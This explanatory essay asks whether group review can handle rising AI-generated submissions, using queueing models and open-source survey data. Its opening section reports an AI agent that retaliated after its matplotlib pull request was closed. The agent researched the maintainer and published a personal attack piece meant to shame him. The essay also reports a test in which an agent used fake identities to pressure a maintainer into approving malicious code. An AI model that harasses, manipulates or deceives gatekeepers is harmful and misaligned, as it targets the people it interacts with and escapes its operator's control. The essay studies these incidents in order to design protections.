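# Can committee review keep up with AI-generated submissions, and does delay return decisions to exposed individuals?

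## Retaliation for rejections, and group decisions as a protection

Open-source software, computer security and academic publishing all rely on gatekeepers, who read submissions from strangers and decide whether to accept them. Many gatekeepers are volunteers.

In an open-source project, the code is public and anyone may propose a change to it by opening a pull request. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project's code, either merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the software, or closes it. GitHub hosts a large share of these projects, and discussions there are usually public and show the account name of everyone who takes part. Security teams handle security reports, in which the sender claims to have found a flaw that an attacker could use. Somebody has to check whether the flaw exists before anyone can fix it or dismiss the report. In peer review, an editor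 at a journal or conference sends a paper to outside researchers, who advise on whether to publish it. The editor can also turn the paper down without asking them, which is called a desk rejection.

Language models can now write plausible versions of all three in minutes, so gatekeepers receive more submissions. Maintainers call the low-value ones AI slop. At first, a person pasted each chatbot output into a form. An AI agent can now do most of this process itself, because it takes actions over many steps, such as opening a pull request or publishing a post, with little or no human direction. It can also act on the gatekeeper's decision. In February 2026, one agent retaliated after a rejection. Retaliation here means an action meant to harm or pressure a gatekeeper because of a decision.

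### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a programming library for drawing charts in Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. The fullest record of the case is his own series of four posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has copied three of them.

The pull request grew out of issue #31130, in which Shambaugh described a small possible speed gain from replacing a function that stacks arrays of numbers with a faster one. It was a "good first issue", a task the project reserves so that new programmers can learn how contributing works. Shambaugh later explained that writing up the issue and measuring the gain took him longer than making the change himself would have.

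An account named MJ Rathbun took up the task in pull request #31132. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software, then about two weeks old, that lets people run such agents on their own computers. Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), an entry on the agent's blog, describes how the agent developed the code. The first version replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files and failed the project's automated tests almost immediately. The agent then reduced the change to nine replacements in four files, which passed.

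Shambaugh closed the pull request on 11 February, commenting that the agent's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". Matplotlib's contributing guide also forbids bots and agents from interacting directly with the project. This is the only explicit ban on agent accounts among the policies that *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares. The paper treats the closure as enforcement of that ban, although Shambaugh's comment cited only the issue's restriction to human contributors.

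It is unclear exactly how long the pull request stayed open. The agent's entry dated 10 February describes it as waiting for review. A later entry, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), dated 11 February, places everything from submission to public attack within "the last two hours". The blogger DeepakNess, in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, puts the agent's reply at about 30 minutes after the closure. If both figures are right, Shambaugh decided within roughly an hour and a half. The two dates are compatible if the agent submitted its code shortly before midnight. However, the agent's entries are unreliable, and disagree even on whether it changed three files or four. It still seems safe to say that one maintainer decided quickly and regarded the decision as routine.

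*Two Hours of War* also lists how the agent assembled its attack. It queried GitHub for Shambaugh's profile and past work on matplotlib, and found at least seven merged pull requests that improved performance, including one with a 25 per cent speedup. The agent claimed 36 per cent for its own change and used the comparison to accuse him of hypocrisy. It published the article as "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and posted a link in the closed thread, addressed to him by account name. The article attributed the rejection to insecurity and a wish to protect a "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh's first post, as copied in the AI Incident Database, it also drew on personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent's list of next steps included watching for his response and perhaps appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers.

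Mossdorf reported in *WTF*, on the German technology site heise, that the agent posted an apology a day later. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept opening pull requests in other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. This is his impression rather than a count, but it suggests that the attack did some damage. The news site Ars Technica then published, and withdrew, a story containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him.

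Meanwhile, the maintainers discussed the proposed change further and concluded that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth having. They would have rejected the change whoever had sent it. This group decision came after the single-person decision and agreed with it. There is no sign that the agent attacked anybody over the group's decision, but this is weak evidence that group decisions protect people, because the agent apologised so soon after its first attack.

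### How far the agent acted on its own

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh quotes their account in his fourth post, and the AI Incident Database also holds it. The operator called the project a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. They wrote that their own involvement was limited to replies of five to ten words, such as an instruction to answer comments without asking first. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. When the agent reported the bad reception, they told it to "act more professional".

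The operator also shared the file that sets the agent's personality, a page of plain English. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to stand down when it is right, but also not to be an "asshole". It contains no instruction to attack people. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down was added.

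Little of this can be checked. The best independent evidence is the GitHub activity log in Shambaugh's third post, also in the AI Incident Database. It shows the account active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack eight hours in. No single person could keep that up, so software was almost certainly doing the routine work. The log does not rule out that someone sent the software an instruction in the eighth hour. The operator could have done so, has published no record of the messages, and has an obvious reason to play down their own role.

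Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. He was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility, including the evidence against the one he favours, and his ordering looks right. An agent account is known to have researched a named maintainer and published a personal attack on him soon after he closed its pull request. It is likely but unproven that no human asked for the attack.

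Shambaugh thinks the exact answer matters little, because personal harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace either way. It matters somewhat more for choosing a protection, because an agent reacting to a closed thread may well target whoever is named on the closing comment, while a person with a grudge can use an agent to keep searching after that name is removed.

### How many cases there are

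Shambaugh knew of no earlier case in which an AI agent attacked a gatekeeper over a rejection, and his still appears to be the only well-documented one. The most similar incident happened during a test. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had created fake online identities and used them to pressure an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off some of the model's safety filters. The maintainer refused, and AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

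The AISI agent used pressure to get an approval, whereas MJ Rathbun retaliated after a refusal. Two incidents, one of them under artificial conditions, can't show how often this happens, and a maintainer who closes an agent's pull request today will probably face nothing worse than another pull request. The incidents do show how such pressure works, so we can ask which procedures would weaken it.

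### What a group decision could change

Committee review requires two or more people to take part before a decision stands. In a single-person decision, one gatekeeper decides alone, whether or not their name is visible. Only one case of retaliation is on record, so nobody can measure whether committees attract less of it, and the argument has to start from how the attack on Shambaugh worked.

That attack depended on a name, which the agent took from the closing comment and used to find material for its accusation in Shambaugh's history. If three maintainers had closed the pull request together, there would have been no single obvious target. The hypocrisy charge, which rested on Shambaugh's own performance work, might have fitted one of the three, and a story about one man's insecurity would have been harder to tell. But a group decision gives less protection against an agent than against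 a human attacker. A human has limited time, while an agent can search three people's histories almost as easily as one. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could reach thousands of victims. If the whole group's names are public, deciding as a group may expose more people to attack.

Shared responsibility also helps after an attack. Shambaugh already understood what an OpenClaw agent was and could spend hours the same day on a public reply, but he doubts that the next targets will be so well prepared. Colleagues who took part in the decision can publicly explain it as their own, which project members who weren't involved cannot quite do.

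Group decisions seem to offer the most solid protection against a rejection being reversed. Shambaugh read the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If a merge needs two maintainers, shaming one of them is not enough to get the code accepted. Under the same rule, the AISI agent would have had to deceive a second person as well. MJ Rathbun also had an appeal to other maintainers on its list, but that is pointless when those maintainers have already said no.

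A project can get this last benefit by requiring two people only for acceptances and letting whoever is available reject submissions alone. Many would find that attractive, because it keeps bad code out and adds no review time for submissions that one person can dismiss at a glance. But it leaves the person who rejects a submission as exposed to retaliation as Shambaugh was. Protecting that person requires the group to take part in rejections too. Where most submissions are slop, most decisions are rejections, so most of the extra reviewer time goes to them.

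How well a group protects its members also depends on what the submitter can see. When a panel decides together, and signs with every member's name, pressure on one member cannot reverse the decision, and a rejected contributor knows whom to ask for an explanation. But every member is still exposed to the kind of search the agent ran. If the panel decides together but stays anonymous, the submitter learns only that it exists and has no names to search. Outside reviewers at many journals work this way, although the editor who sends the decision often signs it. This protection lasts only while the names stay secret, which may not be long in a project with four or five active maintainers.

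An unsigned decision, issued in the name of a team, a journal or a bot account, is easily mistaken for a group decision, but one person may have made it. If a single maintainer closes a pull request through a bot account, the submitter sees no name, but the maintainer is still solely responsible for the decision and can still reverse it under pressure. An unsigned decision also would not have hidden Shambaugh very well. He had written the issue that the pull request was meant to solve, so his name would have been easy to find even if a bot had posted the closing comment.

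Hiding reviewers' names makes them less accountable. In his third post, Shambaugh argues that reputation and identity keep people honest, and that agents are dangerous partly because nobody can trace them to a responsible person. Much the same reasoning applies to reviewers. If an anonymous team carelessly rejects a newcomer's honest work, the newcomer has no one to hold to account, and matplotlib had reserved the issue for newcomers. Anonymity is easier to defend when the panel gives reasons and someone outside it can hear complaints.

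All these protections depend on the group reaching a decision. A committee spends more reviewer hours on each decision than one person does, and while it deliberates, new submissions join the backlog of undecided ones. None of the project policies or regulatory frameworks that *Regulating the Machine Contributor* examines has a structural mechanism to protect reviewers' capacity when submissions arrive faster than people can read them. Can groups keep up with AI-generated submissions? When they fall behind, does the delay return decisions to individuals, so that one maintainer clears the queue alone and is named on every closed request?

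## Reviewer hours and waiting time when several people decide

Whether a group keeps up depends on how much reading each decision takes and how much time its members have. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple way to calculate when the group will fall behind.

### The load on reviewers

Load is the number of reviewer hours that submissions need each week, divided by the hours reviewers have available. At a load of 50 per cent, reviewers are busy half the time. Above 100 per cent, more work arrives than they can do, and the backlog grows.

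Many projects begin with a first screening, a quick check that removes some submissions before anyone reads them in full. Every submission then costs some screening time, and each one that passes costs a full reading by every reader:

load = arrivals per week × (screening time + share passed on × readers × reading time) ÷ available hours per week

Suppose a project has four reviewers who each give five hours a week, 20 hours in total. A full reading takes 30 minutes, and for now there is no screening, so every submission is read in full. If one person decides each submission, the project can handle 40 a week. If three people must read each one, a decision takes 1.5 reviewer hours and capacity falls to 13.3 a week. With 12 submissions a week, the load is 30 per cent of capacity with one reader and 90 per cent with three, so the reviewers can keep up either way. With 20 submissions a week,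 the loads are 50 and 150 per cent, and the three-reader group can't keep up.

The same calculation applies to conferences on a larger scale. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, count about three full reviews for each paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and assume that a proper review takes two hours. On that assumption, each extra paper adds six reviewer hours, and the 30,709 papers submitted in 2026 needed about 184,000. The total changes in proportion to the time assumed for each review.

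Small errors in such assumptions can overload a group whose load is 90 per cent. If readings take 35 minutes instead of 30, the three-reader group's load at 12 arrivals rises from 90 to 105 per cent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, discusses an institution that admits work up to its estimated capacity and must finish it within a fixed period. Such an institution needs a safety margin as large as the error in its estimates.

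The available hours can also shrink. If one of the four reviewers leaves, the load at 12 arrivals rises to 120 per cent when three people read each submission, but only to 40 per cent when one does. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, assumes that researchers volunteer to review according to how much their time would contribute there compared with elsewhere. In that model, once AI makes papers easy enough to produce, reviewer capacity can fall even if editors allocate it as well as possible. This result is theoretical, but it is a good reason not to treat the 20 hours as fixed.

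### Backlog and waiting time

Submissions can still wait for an answer when the load is below 100 per cent. By Little's law, the average backlog equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average waiting time from arrival to decision (L = λW). Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains that this is true because an item adds to its own waiting time for as long as it counts towards the queue. If a project receives 12 submissions a week and has nine open on average, its average wait is three quarters of a week, or about five days.

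The law holds whatever order the reviewers work in, even when the arrival rate changes during the period. But, as Little points out, it is useful for measuring, not forecasting. Anyone who knows two of the three averages can calculate the third, but a project can't use the law alone to predict how long its queue will become if it adds a second or third reader.

A forecast needs further assumptions. The simplest queueing model supposes that submissions arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that the work each one needs varies at random, with many quick cases and a few very long ones. It also treats the reviewers' hours as a single stream spread evenly over the week, and assumes that no submitter gives up. The formula is then

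average waiting time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

with both quantities per week and the answer in weeks. At 12 arrivals the one-reader project waits 1/28 of a week, or six hours. The three-reader project waits 1/1.33 of a week, a little over five days. Tripling the reading has multiplied the wait by 21, because the wait depends on spare capacity, and that has fallen from 28 submissions a week to 1.3.

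| | One reader | Three readers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time per decision | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Capacity per week | 40 | 13.3 |
| Load at 12 arrivals | 30% | 90% |
| Average wait at 12 arrivals | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Average backlog at 12 arrivals | 0.4 | 9 |
| Load at 20 arrivals | 50% | 150% |
| Average wait at 20 arrivals | 8 hours | grows without limit |

At 20 arrivals a week, the three-reader backlog grows by 6.7 submissions a week and reaches about 173 after half a year. If the reviewers work in order of arrival, a submission arriving then waits 13 weeks. Applying Little's law to the same half-year gives an average wait of only 4.3 weeks, because the calculation leaves out waiting after the period ends, and the submissions still open have most of their wait ahead of them. When a project is falling behind, its average wait can therefore be much shorter than the wait a new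 contributor faces.

The waits at 12 arrivals are probably too short as well. AI agents may send submissions in bursts, which would violate the assumption of independent arrivals. If the gaps between arrivals vary twice as much as they do in the model, the wait rises to about nine hours with one reader and about 12 days with three, according to a standard approximation. Reviewers also can't really pool their time on one half-hour reading. A person who reviews for five hours a week, spread evenly, takes nearly 17 hours of calendar time to finish a 30-minute reading, even with nothing else in the queue.

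### Parallel reading and quorums

Reviewer hours and delay are different measures. Three people can read a submission at the same time, so an hour and a half of work can be finished sooner than that. The delay usually comes from waiting for reviewers to get round to replying.

Suppose the three readers' response times are independent and exponential with the same average, so a reader who hasn't replied is equally likely to do so in the next hour however long they have had the submission. The average wait for the next reply is then one reader's average response time divided by the number of readers still to reply. The first reply takes a third of that average, the second takes another half, and the last takes one full average more. Waiting for all three therefore takes 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 1.83, times as long as waiting for one particular reader, while waiting for any two takes about 0.83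 times as long. A quorum of two out of three is faster on average than depending on one particular person because it doesn't have to wait for the slowest reader.

When three readers vote, the first two replies settle the majority only if they agree. If each reader is independently right 80 per cent of the time, the first two agree in 68 per cent of cases, and the other 32 per cent require the third reader's reply. On average, a majority decision takes 1.15 times as long as one reader's response.

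A group decision can take longer than that suggests, because response time depends on the load. Suppose the four reviewers in the example keep separate piles. With one reader per submission and 12 arrivals a week, each pile receives three submissions a week and its reviewer has time for ten, so the waiting-time formula gives an average response of one day. With three readers per submission, each pile receives nine a week and the average response is a week. If we treat the piles as independent, which is only roughly right, all three replies take about 13 days, any two take about six, and a majority takes about eight. A quorum shortens the delay, but it saves reviewer hours only if somebody tells the third reader to stop in time.

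### Meetings and disagreement

So far the readers have voted without talking to each other. Communication also takes time, as Sah and Stiglitz (1988) point out in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, an economic study of how organisations decide which projects to accept. If each member needs a fixed time to explain their findings, the total time grows in proportion to the number of members when everyone listens at once, and roughly with the square of that number when they talk in pairs.

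If the three reviewers need five minutes each, a joint meeting takes 15 minutes. All three must attend throughout, so it adds 45 minutes of reviewer time to the 90 spent reading. Meeting about every submission would raise the load at 12 arrivals from 90 to 135 per cent. Meeting only when the readers disagree would still bring it to 112 per cent, because three independent readers who are each right 80 per cent of the time disagree in 48 per cent of cases. Written comments, which most open-source projects use, may take less time than meetings, but a group that plans only for reading time will still underestimate the reviewer hours it needs.

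### Accuracy of a majority

The extra hours do improve decisions. In the example, a majority of three independent readers is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which gives 89.6 per cent, against 80 per cent for a single reader. This is a case of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785): if every voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, a majority vote is more often correct in a larger group.

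At 12 arrivals a week, one reader makes 2.4 wrong decisions and a majority of three makes about 1.2. The improvement takes 12 extra reviewer hours, or roughly ten hours for each mistake avoided. A majority of five would be right 94.2 per cent of the time, at two and a half hours per submission, but going from three readers to five adds less than half as much accuracy as going from one to three. Spending ten hours may be worthwhile to keep a security hole out of widely used software, but hardly to avoid wrongly rejecting a spelling correction.

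This calculation also assumes that people read as carefully as before. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) describes submissions rising much faster than reviewing capacity, often forcing reviewers into hurried evaluations that rely on rules of thumb. In the example, the three-reader group could barely handle 20 arrivals by cutting each reading to 20 minutes. If that lowered each reader's accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent, the majority would be right 78.4 per cent of the time. The group would then be slightly less accurate than one careful reader and use twice the hours.

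Independence is the shakier assumption. If all three readers fall for the same plausible but false explanation, the second and third votes add nothing. Suppose that in half of all cases the three make the same judgement, right or wrong, and in the other half they judge independently. The majority is then right 84.8 per cent of the time, so the group uses the same hours for half the gain in accuracy that full independence would give. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation, common sources of information and strategic voting as reasons votes may be correlated. Discussion before the vote can spread mistakes as well as correct them.

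Keeping a project's readers apart is not enough either. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. In a software project, for example, everyone who knows a piece of code well has probably learned it from the same documentation and colleagues. Readers with different backgrounds may help, since *More, better or different?* (2024) shows that negatively correlated votes raise the guaranteed chance of a correct majority, while positive correlation lowers it. The size of the effect is hard to predict. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), which reviews this literature, explains that groups with identical correlations between pairs of voters can still differ greatly in majority accuracy. The 84.8 per cent figure therefore applies only to one invented pattern of shared mistakes.

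Using AI systems as the extra readers would save human hours, but their errors are correlated too. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers agents that are each right 80 per cent of the time, using error correlations measured between openly available models from different families. Across most of the measured range, between 21 and 90 per cent of a single agent's error rate would remain even with an unlimited number of voters. At the upper end, the committee would still be wrong 18 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one agent.

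The best evidence on human reviewers comes from the NeurIPS conference, which in 2014 and 2021 gave a sample of papers to two separate committees. Both times, as Arbuzov and colleagues recount, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. In 2014 the committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual reviewers therefore disagree a lot, so adding more of them could help. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a simulation to these results and looked at papers in the top 10 per cent but below the top 3 per cent. In the simulation, the conference accepts 74 per cent of these papers with three reviews each and 90 per cent with eight, but reviewing time rises from six hours per paper to 16. The experiments measured only how far reviewers agree, and the simulation counts a mistake that all reviewers share as quality, so the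 true gain in accuracy could well be smaller.

### Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies

Both kinds of cost, reviewer hours and wrong decisions, depend on the order in which people read as well as on how many there are. Sah and Stiglitz compare three arrangements:

- In a committee, every member evaluates every project, and the committee accepts it if enough members approve.
- In a hierarchy, each level evaluates only the projects that the level below has approved, and a project needs the approval of every level.
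- In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, and a project moves to another evaluator only after a rejection.

Under the rule from the matplotlib discussion, two people must approve a merge, but anyone can reject one alone. This is a two-level hierarchy if the second person looks only after the first has approved.

An example with 100 submissions, 20 of them good, shows the differences. Assume again that readers judge independently and are right 80 per cent of the time, whether a submission is good or bad. The committee has three members and decides by majority, while the hierarchy and polyarchy each have up to three readers.

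| Per 100 submissions | Readings | Good ones accepted (of 20) | Bad ones accepted (of 80) | Rejections | Rejections by one reader alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 100 | 16 | 16 | 68 | 68 |
| Committee | 300 | 18 | 8 | 74 | 0 |
| Hierarchy | 148 | 10 | 1 | 89 | 68 |
| Polyarchy | 220 | 20 | 39 | 41 | 0 |

The hierarchy needs half as many readings as the committee because most bad submissions fail at the first reader. At 20 arrivals a week, its load would be 74 per cent, compared with 150 per cent for the committee. It accepts almost no bad submissions, but it also rejects nearly half of the good ones, and one person alone makes about three quarters of its rejections. The polyarchy is the only arrangement that needs fewer readings than the committee and still has several people make every rejection. However, it accepts about half of the bad submissions, which no project could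 tolerate in code that others depend on, and its load at 20 arrivals a week is 110 per cent.

If evaluation cost nothing, a committee could never do worse than a hierarchy or a polyarchy, since it can adopt either one's acceptance rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that both gain on committees as evaluation becomes more expensive, and that where a committee is still the best choice, its optimal size shrinks. They also show that hierarchies gain on committees when the proportion of good projects falls. Their earlier working paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984), found the conditions that favour polyarchies over hierarchies more plausible, but a polyarchy gives every bad submission several chances, which makes it a poor fit for a queue full of AI slop. AI-generated submissions make reviewer time scarcer and lower the average quality of the queue, and both changes favour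 hierarchies.

Sah and Stiglitz object that a hierarchy may take longer than a committee because its reviewers read in sequence rather than at the same time. This objection is strong when reviewers have plenty of spare time, but when they are busy, the reviewer hours a hierarchy saves matter more. At 12 arrivals, the waiting-time formula gives a wait of about 11 hours for the hierarchy and more than five days for the committee.

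The analysis measures an organisation's performance as profit from accepted projects minus the cost of evaluation, and leaves out harm to the person who rejects a project. An organisation worried about retaliation therefore has a reason to use more committee review than is optimal in the model, although nobody knows how much more.

### A first screening by one person

Reviewers at the lowest level of a hierarchy don't have to read the whole submission. Suppose one person in the example spends three minutes on each arrival and removes 70 per cent, and three readers examine the rest in full. The average submission then takes 3 minutes of screening plus 0.3 × 90 minutes of reading, or 30 minutes in total. At 20 arrivals the load falls from 150 to 50 per cent, the same as when one person reads everything in full, and the submissions that pass screening still get three readers.

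Screening saves more reviewer time when the group is larger. Removing a submission after a three-minute screening saves 27 minutes if one person would have read it and 87 minutes if three would have. A project that adopted committee review to protect its members therefore has more to gain from letting one person turn submissions away before the committee sees them.

The committee can't correct a screener's mistaken removals because it never sees those submissions. If the screener wrongly removes 5 per cent of the good submissions, the chance that a good one is accepted falls from 89.6 to 85.1 per cent. The saving also depends on how easy slop is to recognise. If AI-generated submissions improve until a three-minute check can remove only 30 per cent of them, the load at 20 arrivals is back up to 110 per cent.

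Screening also shifts most rejections from the committee to one person. Of 20 weekly submissions, one person turns away 14 and the committee decides six. If the committee accepts half of those six, 14 of the project's 17 weekly rejections, or 82 per cent, are single-person decisions. Even if the committee rejected all six, the share would be 70 per cent. Shambaugh's closing of the matplotlib pull request was a screening decision of this kind, based on who had sent the code, not the code itself.

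## Pull request backlogs in open-source projects

The project in these calculations is invented, and a real one could be far below or far above its limit. It is hard to tell which, because researchers have hardly ever counted how many pull requests are waiting. They have counted how many pull requests projects receive and merge, and they have asked maintainers about their workload.

### Maintainers' estimates

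In October 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many large open-source projects, published a survey report with Sam Boysel as lead author. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) summarises the results for the foundation. Respondents estimated that 25 per cent of incoming pull requests were low-quality, AI-generated submissions. In projects with more than 50 contributors the estimate was 31 per cent, and 64 per cent of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review cycles. Burnout has replaced code quality as the main worry in these larger projects.

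The survey had a small sample of 234 people, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. It included contributors as well as maintainers, so the figures for maintainers of large projects come from only part of the sample. If that part had 60 people, the margin of error on the 64 per cent figure would be about 12 percentage points either way, even with perfectly random sampling. The slop figures are also estimates from memory, and nobody inspected the pull requests. Zorz describes the slop as "low quality or AI-generated", which would include clumsy code written by hand and good code written with AI. Carter's narrower wording is probably the right one, because it comes from the organisation that ran the survey.

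The published figures don't establish Zorz's conclusion that large projects fail to spread the extra load across their reviewers. If one project has ten times the submissions of another but only five times the reviewers, its average load per reviewer is twice as high, however evenly they share the work. Testing the conclusion would require comparing submissions per available reviewer hour. The 50-person threshold is also based on contributors, and a project with hundreds of contributors may have only a handful of people who can merge code.

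Popularity explains at least some of the difference. According to ITmedia's Japanese report on the survey, *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」* (2026), 69 per cent of maintainers in large projects have seen contributions increase since generative AI came into wide use, compared with 59 per cent of all maintainers. Slop is also very unevenly distributed. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) counts fewer than five flagged pull requests in most affected repositories and 454 in one.

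The higher share of slop would by itself add little work. At 25 per cent, there are 33 slop pull requests for every 100 others, and at 31 per cent there are 45. If all pull requests take equally long to read, the difference adds 9 per cent to the hours needed. The gap between small and large projects must be somewhat wider, because the 25 per cent average includes large projects. Even so, the growth in total submissions probably matters more.

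Complaints about slow reviews can persist even though survey respondents who use AI said it cuts their reviewing time by more than 40 per cent. If each review takes 40 per cent less time, a two-thirds rise in submissions returns the total reviewing time to its previous level.

### Pull requests and merges in 294 repositories

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) is based on GitHub's records. Its title compares AI slop to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send a server so many requests that it can no longer answer its real users.

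The researchers started from a directory of projects that welcome newcomers and kept 294 repositories with at least 5,000 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity, and steady activity from 2023 to 2025. These contained about 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues, the discussion threads in which people report bugs or propose work. The researchers removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, so an agent with a human-sounding name, such as MJ Rathbun, would have stayed in the data.

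They then used a Bayesian structural time-series model, which estimates the usual weekly level and variation of each measure from 2023 and 2024 data and projects them through 2025, the year in which practitioners' complaints about AI converged. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual figures and this forecast.

| Compared with the forecast for 2025 | Pull requests per week | Share merged |
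|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.8% (520 more) | −1.1% |
| Recurring contributors | +6.9% (497 more) | −3.5% |
| One-time contributors | +5.8% (25 more) | −18.2% |

These are relative changes. The share of pull requests merged fell by about nine percentage points for one-time contributors (people who sent a repository exactly one pull request or issue), which implies a drop from roughly 50 to 41 per cent.

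AI tools reached all the projects at about the same time, so the model has no comparison group and its estimates of AI's effect include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. Afroz and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub's general growth could have contributed. As a check, they reran the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. They found a false effect on issues but not on pull requests, which makes the pull request results more credible and the issue results, including an apparent 8 per cent fall in number, much less reliable.

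The results only partly fit the comparison with an attack. About 95 per cent of the extra pull requests came from recurring contributors, and one-time contributors accounted for only about one in 18 pull requests to begin with. If strangers had each sent one piece of slop and disappeared, more of the increase would have come from one-time contributors. Some recurring contributors may be accounts that send slop repeatedly, because two submissions are enough to count as recurring. Others are probably regular developers who now write more code with AI.

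The researchers use Kibana, a data-visualisation tool built mainly by the company Elastic, as an example. It received an average of 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. The increase of 181 equals about a third of the 520 extra pull requests in the whole sample. The two figures have different baselines, so this isn't Kibana's exact share, but a few very busy projects could account for much of the overall increase.

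The changes in merge rates are also uncertain. The overall fall of 1.1 per cent is smaller than the fall in either group, even though the mix of the two groups barely changed. This can happen because the researchers forecast each series separately, and it suggests that the smaller percentages are not very precise. Pull requests from late 2025 also had less time to be merged before the researchers collected the data, so if the analysis counts open pull requests as unmerged, some of the decline is only delay. The fall for one-time contributors is large enough that it probably reflects a real change.

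A rise of 6.8 per cent can go unnoticed in a project with reviewer time to spare but overwhelm one that is already near capacity. In the earlier example with 12 arrivals a week, it would add about ten minutes to the six-hour wait when one person reads each submission. When three people read each one, the load would rise from 90 to 96 per cent and the average wait from five days to nearly two weeks. The study doesn't measure reviewer hours or waiting times, so it can't show how many projects are that close to capacity.

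Merge rates don't measure waiting times either. A merge rate can fall because maintainers reject more pull requests, and if they reject them quickly, the queue stays short. In an extreme case, RedMonk (2026) reports that the drawing tool tldraw automatically closes all outside pull requests, so outsiders' merge rate is zero even though they don't wait for a decision.

Afroz and colleagues also surveyed 229 open-source practitioners about possible responses, which bears on Zorz's claim about sharing the load. Only 34 per cent thought their project likely to rotate the sorting of submissions among more people or ask the community to help, the lowest figure for any of the 11 strategies. Closing submissions with obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites, without review was favoured by 71 per cent. Some large projects may fail to share the load because they lack contributors with the time,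 expertise and willingness to do the work.

### A company with paid reviewers

The best measurements of delay come from a private company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, and the firm paid for AI coding tools without usage limits.

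Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and reached a more cautious main estimate of 1.46 times. But reviewers have to handle every pull request, whatever caused the increase. The number of developers also grew, so the firm produced 3.1 times as many pull requests overall. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

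The firm coped by reducing human review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. About half received only an approval without comment, as before. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

He et al. tracked the 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge, which the slowest tenth of merged pull requests exceed. It peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. But among pull requests that a person had reviewed with comments, it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The overall figure fell because more pull requests bypassed careful human review, which remained slower than before the surge.

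This may have done little harm. The firm did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, and developers were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues point out that these coarse measures miss security incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. These results rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not slower damage.

Most of the differences between open-source projects and this firm leave the projects worse off. The firm can hire reviewers, pay for AI review and assign the work, and its authors are colleagues who will still be there when something breaks. A volunteer project has to wait for someone to offer to review, and may never hear from the author again. However, the firm's pull requests tripled, while those in the open-source sample were only 6.8 per cent above forecast. If volunteers are overwhelmed even by that increase,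 many must have had very little spare capacity to start with.

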